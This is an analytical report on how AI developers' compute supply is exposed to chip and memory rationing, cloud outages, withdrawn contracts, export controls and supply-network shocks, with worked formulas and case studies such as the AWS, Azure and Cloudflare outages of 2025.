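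Less is public about the payments, beyond the reports that TSMC's customers pay months ahead and that memory buyers offered to fund new SK Hynix lines. In October 2025, OpenAI announced letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 memory wafers a month, but a letter of intent is a much weaker commitment than a paid reservation.

An analyst can model reservations by filling contracted orders first and dividing any remaining supply in proportion to the remaining orders. Suppose the larger buyer in the example has reserved 50 of its 60 units and the smaller buyer 20 of its 40. The 70 available units exactly cover the reservations, so the larger buyer loses 17% of its order and the smaller one 50%. Both losses fall between the results for proportional rationing and for priority to the larger buyer.

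A reservation may not hold in a disaster. Supply contracts often excuse a seller from full delivery after an event outside its control. US state commercial codes then require a seller of goods to divide its remaining output among customers in a "fair and reasonable" way, and allow it to include regular customers who have no current contract. A court might well accept proportional rationing as fair. The contract can change these rules, and contracts with Asian manufacturers may fall under other laws.

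#### Suppliers that finance their customers

Some suppliers have a further reason to serve a particular developer, because it owes them money. Broadcom is financing Anthropic's chip rent with notes that can reach $42 billion, and their 9% interest compounds instead of falling due in cash, Rijo reports. Broadcom therefore needs Anthropic to have working chips that earn enough to repay the notes. This improves Anthropic's place in Broadcom's queue, but Broadcom still can't deliver TPUs that TSMC hasn't made, and the loan doesn't directly raise its priority at TSMC.

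OpenAI has a different arrangement with AMD, which agreed in October 2025 to let OpenAI acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in stages, partly as OpenAI deploys AMD's chips. AMD benefits from large, visible deliveries to OpenAI, and OpenAI has a reason to keep buying.

Financing can also make a shortage worse. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. If a chip shortage held back its sales, Anthropic might miss those targets and have less money to buy scarce compute.

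### When the cloud provider is also a rival

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic but also need it for their own competing AI products. In its October prospectus, Anthropic warned that they could "prioritize their own compute needs", as Forlini reported. It also warned that they might learn about its business and compute requirements and use that knowledge in their own strategies. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), citing a Reuters report, says an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus warned that cloud providers can see Anthropic's commercial terms and that this may influence how they allocate compute.

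A cloud provider that puts its own needs first can deepen a shortage for its customers. If a provider uses half of its accelerators itself, loses 30% of the total and keeps its own half intact, its outside customers together lose 60% of their capacity.

The usual reply is that these providers would be hurting their own investment. Amazon is projected to own 14.7% of Anthropic after the share sale, and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Amazon has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors noted that Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mostly from its Anthropic shares. That paper gain was larger than Anthropic's average minimum annual payment to Amazon's cloud.

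The providers also earn fees by selling Anthropic's models. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, according to EconoTimes. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of such sales in 2025. At that rate, marketplace fees for those nine months would have been about $2.3 billion.

These interests differ greatly in size. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs equalled 48% of its revenue in the second quarter, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Imagine compute that earns Anthropic $100, and treat the whole $48 cost as rent to one cloud provider. Let that provider own 14.7% of Anthropic and collect a 16% fee on the 44% of sales that go through its marketplace. If it takes the compute back, it gives up:

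$48 rent + $7 fees + (14.7% × $45 of Anthropic's lost profit) ≈ $62

The provider gains from the switch only if its own products would earn more than about $62 with the same compute. Rent makes up most of that, and the shareholding less than $7. The often-cited shareholdings are therefore weak protection against a provider that needs the capacity for a few weeks.

Equity stakes matter more in a long shortage. At a valuation of $2 trillion, the figure 龙 uses, a lasting 10% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon about $29 billion, so Amazon would have good reason not to leave Anthropic short of compute for years. Amazon's stake is unlikely to give it much say over Anthropic, since strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which generally carry no votes, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

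Forlini reports that Anthropic's own data-centre programme is partly an attempt to depend less on these competitors. Cloud providers would not decide who gets the finished capacity in those data centres, but Anthropic would still wait for chips alongside everyone else.

### Export licences and priority orders

Governments can override a supplier's choice of customers by using export licences to decide which foreign buyers may receive chips. The United States has required licences for sales of advanced accelerators to China since October 2022, and separate rules cover Chinese companies' remote use of chips. Refusing a licence can help other customers. If a government bars the larger buyer in the example, the smaller one can still get all 40 of its units even though output has fallen by 30%. The benefit is smaller when the chips were designed for the barred market, as Nvidia's H20 was for China.

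Export licence rules can also give some buyers priority. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Exporters had to certify that American customers had enough supply and that production for China wouldn't divert foundry capacity from them. This put American buyers ahead of Chinese ones but left Nvidia to decide the order among the Americans. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers first refusal by law. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final bill.

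The US government can intervene directly through the Defense Production Act, whose main powers Congress must renew periodically. The Act lets it attach a priority rating to an order it needs for national defence. The supplier must generally accept a rated order and reschedule unrated ones if it can't otherwise deliver on time. A rated order could therefore delay other customers' orders at TSMC's Arizona factory or Micron's American plants. The government couldn't compel TSMC's factories in Taiwan this way, but it could still claim finished chips made there by placing a rated order with Nvidia.

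A priority order makes any shortage worse for everyone else. If the government takes 20 of the 70 available units, only 50 remain for orders of 100. Under proportional rationing, each buyer now loses 50% of its order. If the supplier instead favors the larger buyer, that buyer loses 17% and the smaller one gets nothing.

### Reporting a range when contracts are secret

Since outsiders rarely know the rule, the safest method is to calculate the loss under each plausible rule and report the lowest and highest results. In the first table, the smaller buyer loses between 0% and 75% and the larger one between 0% and 50%. Evidence can narrow these ranges. If nothing suggests that small customers are served first, the analyst can drop the smaller-first and random-order rows, which changes the smaller buyer's range to 25–75% and the larger buyer's to 0–33%.

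The last step is to convert these delivery losses into exposure. If the affected deliveries would have provided a third of the smaller buyer's compute over the year, its exposure is between 8% and 25%.

When Pichler and Farmer applied four rationing rules to Covid lockdowns in Germany, Italy and Spain, using data on 54 industries, the choice of rule changed the results more than the choice of country did. Proportional rationing cut output by more than 80% in all three countries. When industries served other businesses before final consumers, and divided supplies among those businesses proportionally, output fell by about 60% in Italy and by more than 70% in the other two. Largest-first and random rationing brought the economies close to total collapse.

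These losses are far too large to be forecasts, because the model leaves out inventories and substitute suppliers. For small supply shocks, largest-first rationing did less harm than proportional rationing, since most customers still received everything they had ordered. Pichler and Farmer also warn that it's hard to determine from data which rule firms follow, which is a good reason to report results under several rules.

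The ends of different developers' ranges can't be added together. In the first table, the larger and smaller buyers each lose 30 units in their worst case, which adds up to 60 when only 30 are missing. An analyst comparing several developers should therefore work out one complete allocation for each rule and check that the losses add up to the shortage.

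## Measuring exposure to cloud outages and withdrawn capacity

A developer can also lose compute that is already running. A cloud provider's software may fail for a few hours, an attack may wreck a data centre for months, or a provider or government may end the developer's access to machines that still work. The same formula covers all of these losses:

exposure = Σ (share lost − share moved) × duration ÷ length of the period

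The share lost is the fraction of the developer's compute that stops, and the share moved is the fraction whose work restarts elsewhere. The sum runs over periods in which both shares stay constant. Suppose a developer's total compute stays level and one site provides 20% of it.

| Loss | Course of events | Worst moment | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short outage | The site fails for 14.5 hours and no work moves | 20% | 0.03% |
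| Lasting damage | Other sites take over none of the work for one month, half of it for five months and three-quarters for six | 20% | 8.3% |
| Withdrawal | The provider gives three months' notice, and a full replacement arrives six months after the site is gone | 20% | 10% |

Over the year, the damage removes about 250 times as much compute as the outage. Lost compute doesn't measure the harm to users, though, so for outages an analyst should also calculate the service lost by multiplying the share of requests that fail by the duration. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic between websites and their users, failed for about 25 minutes for 28% of the applications that use it, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). That averages about seven minutes of complete failure across all the applications, though each affected application lost the full 25.

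Training needs its own calculation. A training run regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state, and an interrupted run has to go back to the last one:

training time lost = outage + time since the last checkpoint + restart time

If an outage begins an hour after a checkpoint and lasts three hours, and restarting takes another two, the developer loses six hours of training. The developer can finish the run later, but a user who needed an answer at noon may have no use for it in the evening.

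### The single-failure test

Operators of power grids plan for the loss of any single line or generator. A developer can apply the same test by removing its largest provider, region or site and asking what share of its service survives:

surviving service = min(1, (*U* − *u* + *k* + *g*) ÷ *U*)

*U* is the compute users need at peak demand, and *u* is the part of it that fails. *k* is spare capacity elsewhere, and *g* is surviving capacity the developer takes from training.

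A hypothetical developer has 100 units of compute and uses 60 to serve users and 40 for training. Cloud A supplies 50 units, 40 of which serve users, and Clouds B and C supply the other 50. Cloud A's largest region holds 30 units, 24 of which serve users. The largest site in that region holds 20 units, 16 of which serve users.

| What fails | Compute lost | Users served, no spare capacity | Users served, 15 spare units | Users served if training gives way, no spare capacity | Training that then continues |
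|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud A | 50% | 33% | 58% | 83% | 0% |
| Its largest region | 30% | 60% | 85% | 100% | 25% |
| Its largest site | 20% | 73% | 98% | 100% | 50% |

The developer can lose the region and still serve every user, but only by stopping three-quarters of its training. These results assume that its models already run on every cloud's chips. They also ignore the time it takes to move the work, which may be minutes if copies of the model are already loaded elsewhere, or hours if engineers have to start new servers.

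A developer with *n* equal providers can use at most (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity if it is to pass the test without cutting training. It must keep half of its machines idle if it has two providers, or a quarter if it has four. Few developers can have left that much capacity idle during the shortage of 2026, so their main reserve was probably the compute they could divert from training.

SpaceX would be Anthropic's largest supplier at full delivery, providing an estimated 35–52% of the compute from its main cloud suppliers. Losing SpaceX would leave 48–65% of that compute. Anthropic could then serve all its users only if their peak demand fit within the remaining compute and their work could run on the remaining chips.

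### Outages that reached AI services

Providers publish detailed reports on their largest failures. The times in the next table come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, Cloudflare (2025) and, for the failure in Sweden, Microsoft's *Azure status history*. The times for Microsoft's 2025 outage come from *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a notice by Cambrionix, a Microsoft customer.

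| Date | What failed | Time to full recovery | AI services affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | Amazon's Northern Virginia region | 14 h 32 min | Perplexity (3 h 2 min), ChatGPT, Alexa+ |
| 29 October 2025 | Azure Front Door, the entry point for web traffic to many Microsoft services | 8 h 24 min | None among the main services reported |
| 18 November 2025 | Cloudflare's global network | 5 h 46 min | ChatGPT and Sora (2 h 37 min), Claude's website (3 h 17 min) |
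| 29 September 2026 | Microsoft's AI services in central Sweden | 5 h 55 min | Azure OpenAI Service (intermittent failures throughout) |

The times for individual AI services come from copies of the developers' own status notices. Pingoru's *Perplexity incident* (2025) reproduces the log from Perplexity, an AI search company. Most of Perplexity's services were working again at 09:40 UTC, the same minute that AWS says customers' connections to AWS's database had recovered. The AWS region took almost 12 more hours to recover fully, so an analyst who used Amazon's total outage time would overstate the length of Perplexity's outage nearly fivefold.

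Even the provider's own figure depends on when it considers the outage over. Cloudflare's outage lasted 5 hours 46 minutes if measured until every system was normal, but 3 hours 10 minutes if measured until most traffic was flowing. A month later, Cloudflare described it as about 2 hours 10 minutes of significant failures.

A status notice starts when someone posts it, which may be after the outage began. OpenAI (2025) first posted at 12:12 that it was investigating and later blamed a third-party provider. IsDown's *Access issues affecting OpenAI websites* (2025) records a fix at 14:49. IsDown's *Elevated errors on claude.ai* (2025) lists Anthropic's notice as running from 12:03 to 15:20. If those times are in UTC, as the match with Cloudflare's repair at 14:30 suggests, both companies posted more than half an hour after Cloudflare's failures began. The durations in the table are therefore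 probably too short.

Compute can also keep working while users are cut off from it. In an undated notice about another Cloudflare outage, which lasted about four hours, OpenAI described its own services for software developers as "fully available and healthy". Some users' requests still timed out, even though compute exposure was zero. Amazon's outage in October also didn't harm servers that were already running. A training run on those servers could probably have continued, provided it didn't need to start new servers or use the failed database.

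Compute contracts can understate a developer's exposure to cloud outages, as ChatGPT's failure on 20 October suggests. Users lost access to ChatGPT around the time Amazon disclosed the fault, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025), and Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) lists OpenAI among the companies that reported disruptions. But Amazon didn't announce its large compute contract with OpenAI until November, so a list of OpenAI's announced compute suppliers on the day of the outage would have shown little or no exposure to Amazon. ChatGPT presumably relied on Amazon for some supporting software, either directly or through another supplier.

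### Why separate providers can fail together

A second provider protects a developer only if the two don't fail for the same reason. Suppose clouds A and B are each down 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about 32 seconds a year. Now let all traffic to both clouds pass through one network company that is down 0.05% of the time:

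chance that both are unreachable = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ₐ × *p*ᵦ

Here *c* is the chance that the shared network is down, and *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the chances that each cloud is down. The developer now loses both clouds for 4.4 hours a year, about 500 times as long as before, and almost all of that time comes from outages of the shared network.

The single-failure test should therefore remove shared parts as well as providers. Suppose a developer serves 60% of its users from cloud A and 40% from cloud B, with no spare capacity. It could still serve 40% of its users if cloud A failed, but none if the network company that both clouds rely on failed. If half of cloud A's machines and all of cloud B's draw on the same power grid, a grid failure that outlasts the backup generators would leave the developer able to serve 30%.

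#### One control system inside a region

Amazon divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres meant to fail separately. The October outage began in the software that updates the internet addresses for DynamoDB, a widely used Amazon database. Independent copies of this software ran in three zones. One copy was running slowly and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. A second copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address. All the zones shared that list, so their physical separation did not prevent the outage.

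The fault then spread to other systems. The software that manages Amazon's physical servers contacts each one every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. When the database came back, this software had to register so many servers again that registrations expired before it could finish. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this, and customers had trouble starting new servers until early afternoon. Meanwhile, a backlog of network updates caused errors in the load balancers, which distribute requests among servers.

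A developer would normally replace failed servers by starting new ones, so the outage removed both capacity and the means of replacing it. An analyst should assume that little work can move within a region whose control system has failed. Other regions were mostly unaffected, but for about an hour and a half, customers everywhere were unable to run queries on Amazon's data-warehouse service with one type of login, because the service checked those logins in Northern Virginia.

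#### One configuration sent everywhere

Azure Front Door runs at more than 210 locations, and traffic can move between them if a site or a whole region fails. On 29 October a faulty customer configuration reached every location. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) report in *Azure Front Door* that the configuration passed every health check because the crash came later, during a clean-up step. By then it had also been saved as the "last known good" version, which Microsoft would use to undo a bad change. Reloading the configurations took about 4.5 hours.

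InfoQ (2025) reported that Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites became very slow. Microsoft's notice, in Centrilogic's *Azure Front Door* (2025), also lists a service that businesses use to log in their own customers, so users could have been locked out of applications that were otherwise working. *Azure AFD Outage*, by the insurance firm Parametrix, estimates that the outage's footprint, measured by usage and the number of companies affected, was about a third the size of the Amazon outage's.

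Cloudflare had a similar failure three weeks later, when a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that its software uses to recognise automated traffic. Cloudflare sends a new version of the file to its whole network every few minutes, and the software crashed when the file exceeded a fixed limit. About 20% of the world's websites use Cloudflare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic rent different chips, but they lost service within minutes of each other because both used Cloudflare.

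Releasing changes in stages can limit such failures. On 9 October, three weeks before the larger Azure outage, different faulty data reached only some of Front Door's locations and reduced availability by about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa.

#### Failures in one region and in many

Microsoft's two failures in September 2026 show why an analyst should ask how many regions share a system. In central Sweden, engineers updated an internal service at the busiest time of day and emptied its caches of recently used data. Requests to another system rose to about 20 times their normal level. Its servers could no longer reach their database, so they failed an automatic health check and restarted repeatedly.

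Microsoft sells OpenAI's models there in several forms. Global deployments can send requests to other regions, but regional deployments run in only one, so two customers using the same model could have very different exposure. OpenAI's own compute wasn't affected, so this outage counts toward its exposure only if the analyst includes the machines Microsoft runs.

The next day, an overloaded control system disrupted network management in at least 33 Azure regions, and some private connections to customers' networks failed. Microsoft said customers could have done nothing to avoid it. Using a second Azure region would have helped little if both regions were affected.

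Estimating how often such failures happen is harder than measuring how long they last. AWS commits to publishing a report only when an incident has broad and significant effects, so counting its reports misses smaller outages that may have mattered to a single developer.

### Lasting damage in the Gulf

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026).

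Two of the three zones in the Emirates failed at the same time, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. A standard recovery plan allows for the loss of one. A customer that runs three equal zones at two-thirds of capacity can lose one and still carry the full load. If it loses two, the remaining zone can carry only half the load. Zones a few miles apart protect against a local fire but may all be within reach of the same attack.

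On 15 September, AWS said that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the three Emirati zones. It promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027, at least nine months after the whole region went offline. An analyst measuring the loss at such a site should count the full outage, even if most customers leave within weeks, because the capacity they find elsewhere is counted in the share moved.

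AWS said that most of its customers had re-established their operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy, according to a statement quoted by Haranas (2026) in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. A frontier developer might find this harder, since it would need thousands of spare accelerators, and the head of an AWS partner company told Haranas that capacity for running AI models was scarce. Neither Haranas nor Markovic names a frontier developer among the customers that lost capacity. The strikes therefore show that a cloud provider can lose a whole region, but they give little evidence of how quickly a large AI workload could move.

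Storing checkpoints in another region limits how much work a developer loses if a training site is destroyed. If the site is destroyed 18 hours after the developer last copied a checkpoint elsewhere, it loses 18 hours of work, but it loses the whole run if every copy was at the site.

### When a provider can end the contract

A provider that withdraws capacity usually has to give notice, and the developer can use that time to look for a replacement. If it starts looking on the day it receives notice, and the replacement arrives all at once:

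exposure = share × max(0, replacement time − notice) ÷ length of the period

Notice periods vary widely between Anthropic's contracts.

| Supplier | Terms for ending the contract | What Anthropic could lose |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Either side may leave on 90 days' notice | Running compute, after three months |
| Amazon | Anthropic may cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to put it right | Flexibility, since it must keep paying |
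| Microsoft | Anthropic may cancel for Microsoft's breach, or block by block for capacity Microsoft has not delivered | Future compute that never arrives |

The SpaceX term comes from SpaceX's prospectus, as Cape Fear Advisors reported. It applies from early 2027 in a contract that otherwise runs to May 2029. Sean took the other two terms from Anthropic's amended filing.

The SpaceX contract creates the largest exposure of the three. Suppose SpaceX provides 35–52% of Anthropic's compute and gives notice. If Anthropic needs six months to replace all of it, its exposure over the year after the notice is 9–13%. If it needs nine months, its exposure is 18–26%. Six months would be quick, since installing chips that have already been sold can take that long.

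SpaceX has a strong reason to keep the agreement, because Anthropic probably brings in about a third of its revenue, but it might want the machines for xAI. The notice period also helps Anthropic, which can drop expensive compute once its cheaper long-term capacity arrives.

Anthropic has the right to cancel Microsoft capacity that isn't delivered. If 50,000 accelerators fail to arrive, it can avoid paying for them, but it is still 50,000 short, so an analyst should count the shortfall as lost incoming compute. Late delivery is a real possibility, because Sean reports that Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule.

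### When a government restricts access

Chinese developers have used Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

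A rule like this resembles a shared failure, because a developer that loses one overseas data centre can't simply rent the same chips in another, which would also need a licence. The single-failure test should therefore remove all the capacity that one government can restrict, however many companies own it.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (November 2026), *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. That expectation gives a rough idea of Moonshot's exposure. If each release needs a fixed amount of compute and nothing else takes time:

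exposure = 1 − (old gap ÷ new gap)

A gap that doubles from six months to twelve implies that Moonshot would lose half of its compute. If two months of each gap go to work that doesn't depend on compute, the remainder rises from four months to ten, which implies a loss of 60%. The actual delay could be shorter, because Moonshot could release smaller models sooner and the United States may grant some licences.

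## Calculating how a shock spreads through supplier networks

A shortage at a foundry reaches a developer through a chip designer and a cloud provider, and it may combine with other shortages on the way. Economists trace such losses with methods ranging from tables of whole industries to daily simulations of individual companies. These methods can produce very different results, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much a firm can still make when an input runs short.

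An invented case shows the difference. Chip designer A receives 50% fewer wafers from its foundry and 30% less high-bandwidth memory. Wafers make up 40% of A's costs and memory 30%. Cloud X runs only A's chips. Cloud Y gets half of its chips from A and half from a designer that the shortages don't affect. A developer gets 60% of its incoming compute from X and 40% from Y, so A's chips provide 80% of it:

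A's share = (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.8

The developer's percentage loss is 80% of A's percentage loss of output. Weighting the two shortages by cost gives the developer a loss of 23%, while treating both inputs as essential gives a loss of 40%.

### Input-output tables

The economist Wassily Leontief pioneered input-output analysis about a century ago. It starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other. Dividing each purchase by the buyer's total output gives the value of each input that the buyer needs per dollar of output. Industries have to produce enough for each other as well as for final customers, so

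*x* = *Cx* + *d*

where *x* lists the output of every industry, *d* lists the demand from final customers, and *C* is the table of inputs per dollar. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*I* − *C*)⁻¹*d* = *d* + *Cd* + *C*²*d* + …

Here *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1, and (*I* − *C*)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse. The sum on the right adds up the final demand, the inputs needed to meet it, the inputs needed to produce those inputs, and so on.

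Suppose customers want $100 million of cloud services. Each dollar of cloud services requires 50 cents of accelerators, and each dollar of accelerators requires 40 cents of wafers and 30 cents of memory. Meeting the demand therefore takes $50 million of accelerators, $20 million of wafers and $15 million of memory. If foundries also spend 10 cents per dollar of output on cloud services, producing the wafers takes another $2 million of cloud services, which require more accelerators, and so on in ever smaller rounds. The Leontief inverse adds up all the rounds and gives $102.0 million of cloud services, $51.0 million of accelerators, $20.4 million of wafers and $15.3 million of memory.

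This calculation traces orders back to suppliers, so it suits a fall in demand. To trace a shortage forward to customers, an analyst needs a rule for what happens when an input is missing. The simplest rule weights each missing input by its cost:

firm's loss = its own direct loss + Σ (input's share of costs × supplier's loss)

An inverse of the same form solves this equation for every firm at once. Designer A has no direct loss, so

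A's loss = (0.4 × 50%) + (0.3 × 30%) = 29%

and the developer loses 80% of that, or 23%.

Cost weighting understates the loss if memory deliveries stop altogether. A's calculated loss would be only 30% of its output, as if it could ship the other 70% of its accelerators without memory. The error can also grow at every step of the chain. If chips make up half of the clouds' costs and the analyst applies cost weights there too, the developer's calculated loss halves to 12%, even though the hardware is the same.

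### Hulten's theorem and its limits

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten proved a result that seems to justify judging suppliers by their size. In an efficient economy, a small change in one firm's productivity affects total output in proportion to the firm's sales:

change in total output ≈ (firm's sales ÷ GDP) × change in the firm's productivity

Productivity here means how much a firm makes from given inputs. If a firm with sales equal to 1% of GDP becomes 10% less productive, total output falls by about 0.1%. According to the theorem, nothing else about the supply network affects this result, so many economists paid little attention to supply networks.

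The theorem works because resources can move to where they are needed. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) models a small economy in which a supplier that accounts for a fifth of spending becomes 10% less productive. Workers move to that supplier and make up part of the shortfall, so total output falls by 2.2%, close to the 2% that the theorem predicts. If workers can't move and buyers can't change suppliers, total output falls by the full 10%.

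Elliott and Jackson apply the same reasoning to the world market for integrated circuits, which they put at $500 billion. A 5% shock costs about $25 billion in the long run, because that is roughly what buyers must spend to replace the missing output. In the short run, it stops production of 5% of the final goods that contain chips. All goods containing chips are worth around $5 trillion, so the loss is about $250 billion, or ten times as much.

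The theorem can also fail when prices adjust, if the shock is large, because it is only a first approximation. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows this by comparing Walmart with electricity production, each with sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. The theorem predicts equal damage from equal shocks to the two, but shoppers can go to another store, while a factory without power can do very little.

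Baqaee and Farhi's correction depends on how the supplier's sales share changes during the shock. For a single shock it comes to

change in total output ≈ average of the sales shares before and after × change in productivity

with both changes measured in logarithms. When an input is hard to replace, its price rises by proportionally more than its quantity falls, so buyers spend more on it in total. Its sales share rises, and each further unit lost does more damage than the last. When buyers can easily switch, the share falls and the damage is smaller than Hulten's formula predicts. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, Baqaee and Farhi estimate that the correction raises the loss from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output. Those two figures imply that oil's sales share roughly quadrupled.

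High-bandwidth memory shows a milder version of this pattern. Its share of spending on accelerator components rose as it became the bottleneck, which is what one would expect if it is hard to replace. But the share would also have risen if designers had put more memory on each chip.

Baqaee and Farhi find that Hulten's formula is uninformative even for tiny shocks in the extreme case where buyers can't substitute inputs and workers can't move. They also note that buyers can usually switch between firms in the same industry but not between whole industries. The formula may therefore overstate the damage from losing one of many similar cloud companies and understate the damage from a shortage of memory. An analyst should treat TSMC as an industry, because it is nearly the whole foundry industry for accelerators.

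Whether the theorem holds depends partly on the time horizon. In the model in *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026), it fails while firms can't adjust their production, and holds again only in the long run, once prices have adjusted and profits have returned to zero.

### Why shocks to central suppliers do not average out

*The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) shows that shocks to individual sectors need not cancel out across a large economy when many sectors depend on the same supplier. In its simplest case, a star, one sector supplies all the others, so a shock to that sector reaches every other sector, however many there are. Without such a shared supplier, independent shocks to *n* equal sectors tend to cancel out, and the variation in total output shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

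The effect is easy to see with invented figures. Suppose the output of each of 100 equal clouds varies independently, with a standard deviation of 10%. Their average output varies by only 1%. Now suppose that all of them buy from one foundry, whose output also varies by 10%, and that each cloud loses 0.4% of its output for every 1% the foundry loses. The standard deviation of the average becomes

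√(1² + (0.4 × 10)²) ≈ 4.1%

Adding more clouds can reduce the 1% but not the 4% that comes from the foundry.

Real economies lie between a star and a set of unconnected sectors. Using data on US industries, Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that variation in total output shrinks more slowly than 1/*n*^0.15. Dividing the economy into 100 times as many sectors would therefore at most halve the variation, rather than cut it by nine-tenths as it would under the simple argument.

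Much of a shock's effect comes through indirect suppliers. A sector can have few customers and still be central if those customers supply everyone else. ASML, for example, sells to a handful of chipmakers on which all the developers depend. But in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, firms can partly replace a missing input with others, so the model describes ordinary fluctuations better than a complete stoppage.

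### Following a shortage from firm to firm

To estimate the effect of a stoppage, an analyst can assume that a firm's scarcest input limits its output, and then follow the shortage through the network one customer at a time. Elliott and Jackson's procedure for the short run does this in repeated rounds:

1. Cut the output of the suppliers that the shock hits.
2. For each customer, add up the deliveries of each input from all its suppliers, and find the input with the largest percentage shortfall.
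3. Cut the customer's output, and everything it delivers, by that percentage.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no firm's output changes.

In the invented case, designer A has half of its usual wafers and 70% of its usual memory, so it makes half as many chips. Cloud X loses 50% of its new chips and cloud Y loses 25%. The developer loses (0.6 × 50%) + (0.4 × 25%) = 40%.

Elliott and Jackson also prove an upper limit that is quick to calculate. The loss can't exceed the percentage shock multiplied by the share of final production that uses the input anywhere in its supply chain. Both clouds use A's chips, so the limit here is 50%. The developer loses only 40% because cloud Y's other designer is unaffected. If the shock had hit every designer equally, the loss would have reached the limit.

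Loops in the network can cancel the benefit of a second supplier. Suppose a firm buys half of an essential input from supplier P and half from supplier Q, and Q can't work without the firm's product. P's output falls by 10%. In the first round the firm loses 5%, so Q also loses 5%. The firm's loss rises to 7.5%, then 8.75%, and eventually reaches 10%, the same loss it would have had with P as its only supplier. Toolmakers and chipmakers depend on each other in a similar way, although a toolmaker's need for chips is tiny compared with what a chipmaker produces.

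#### The systemic risk index

*Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) applies a more detailed version of this approach to the whole of Hungary. Its economic systemic risk index estimates how much of a country's output would be affected if one firm failed and nobody replaced it. The paper maps the links between 91,595 companies using value-added tax records for 2017, which show who sold to whom and for how much.

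Diem and colleagues divided each firm's inputs into essential and non-essential ones. A tyre maker can't produce without rubber but can manage for a while without consultants. Every firm starts with an output level of 1, and the failed firm drops to 0. In each round, the simulation calculates two limits for every other firm:

essential limit = the lowest value, among the firm's essential inputs, of Σ (supplier's share of that input × supplier's output level)

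non-essential limit = *β* + Σ (supplier's share of all the firm's purchases × supplier's output level)

The sum in the second formula covers only non-essential inputs, and *β* is the essential share of the firm's purchases. The firm's new output level is the lower of the two limits. For designer A, the essential limit is 0.5 because of the wafers. If the other 30% of its purchases are services and A loses half of them, the non-essential limit is 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, so its output level stays at 0.5.

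A separate calculation sends the loss of demand in the other direction, to suppliers:

output level allowed by demand = Σ (customer's share of the firm's sales × customer's output level)

The rounds stop once no firm's level changes by more than one percentage point. Each firm then keeps the lower of its supply and demand levels, and the index adds up the losses, weighted by sales:

index = Σ (firm's share of all sales × (1 − firm's final output level))

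Diem and colleagues also assume that customers can replace a small supplier more easily than a large one, so they multiply each loss by the supplier's market share. Suppose a supplier has 10% of its market and provides half of a customer's supply of one input, and its output falls by 20%. The customer's loss is 10% × 50% × 20% = 1%, compared with 10% if it could find no replacement.

For accelerators, this adjustment depends heavily on how the analyst defines the market. If A's foundry has 90% of the market for advanced chips, A loses 45% when the foundry's output halves. If the analyst instead uses a 72.5% share of all foundry work, as TSMC has, the loss falls to 36%, but that broader market includes factories that make chips for cars and can't make accelerators. With production lines full in 2026, assuming no replacement was probably more accurate than either figure.

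The Hungarian results show how much depends on which inputs count as essential.

| Assumption | Firms in the riskiest group | Output affected if any one of them fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every input is essential to every firm | 66 | About 42% |
| Every input is essential to makers of physical goods, none to other firms | 47 | About 23% |
| Only physical goods are essential, and only to makers of physical goods | 32 | About 23% |
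| No input is essential to any firm | No distinct group | Much less |

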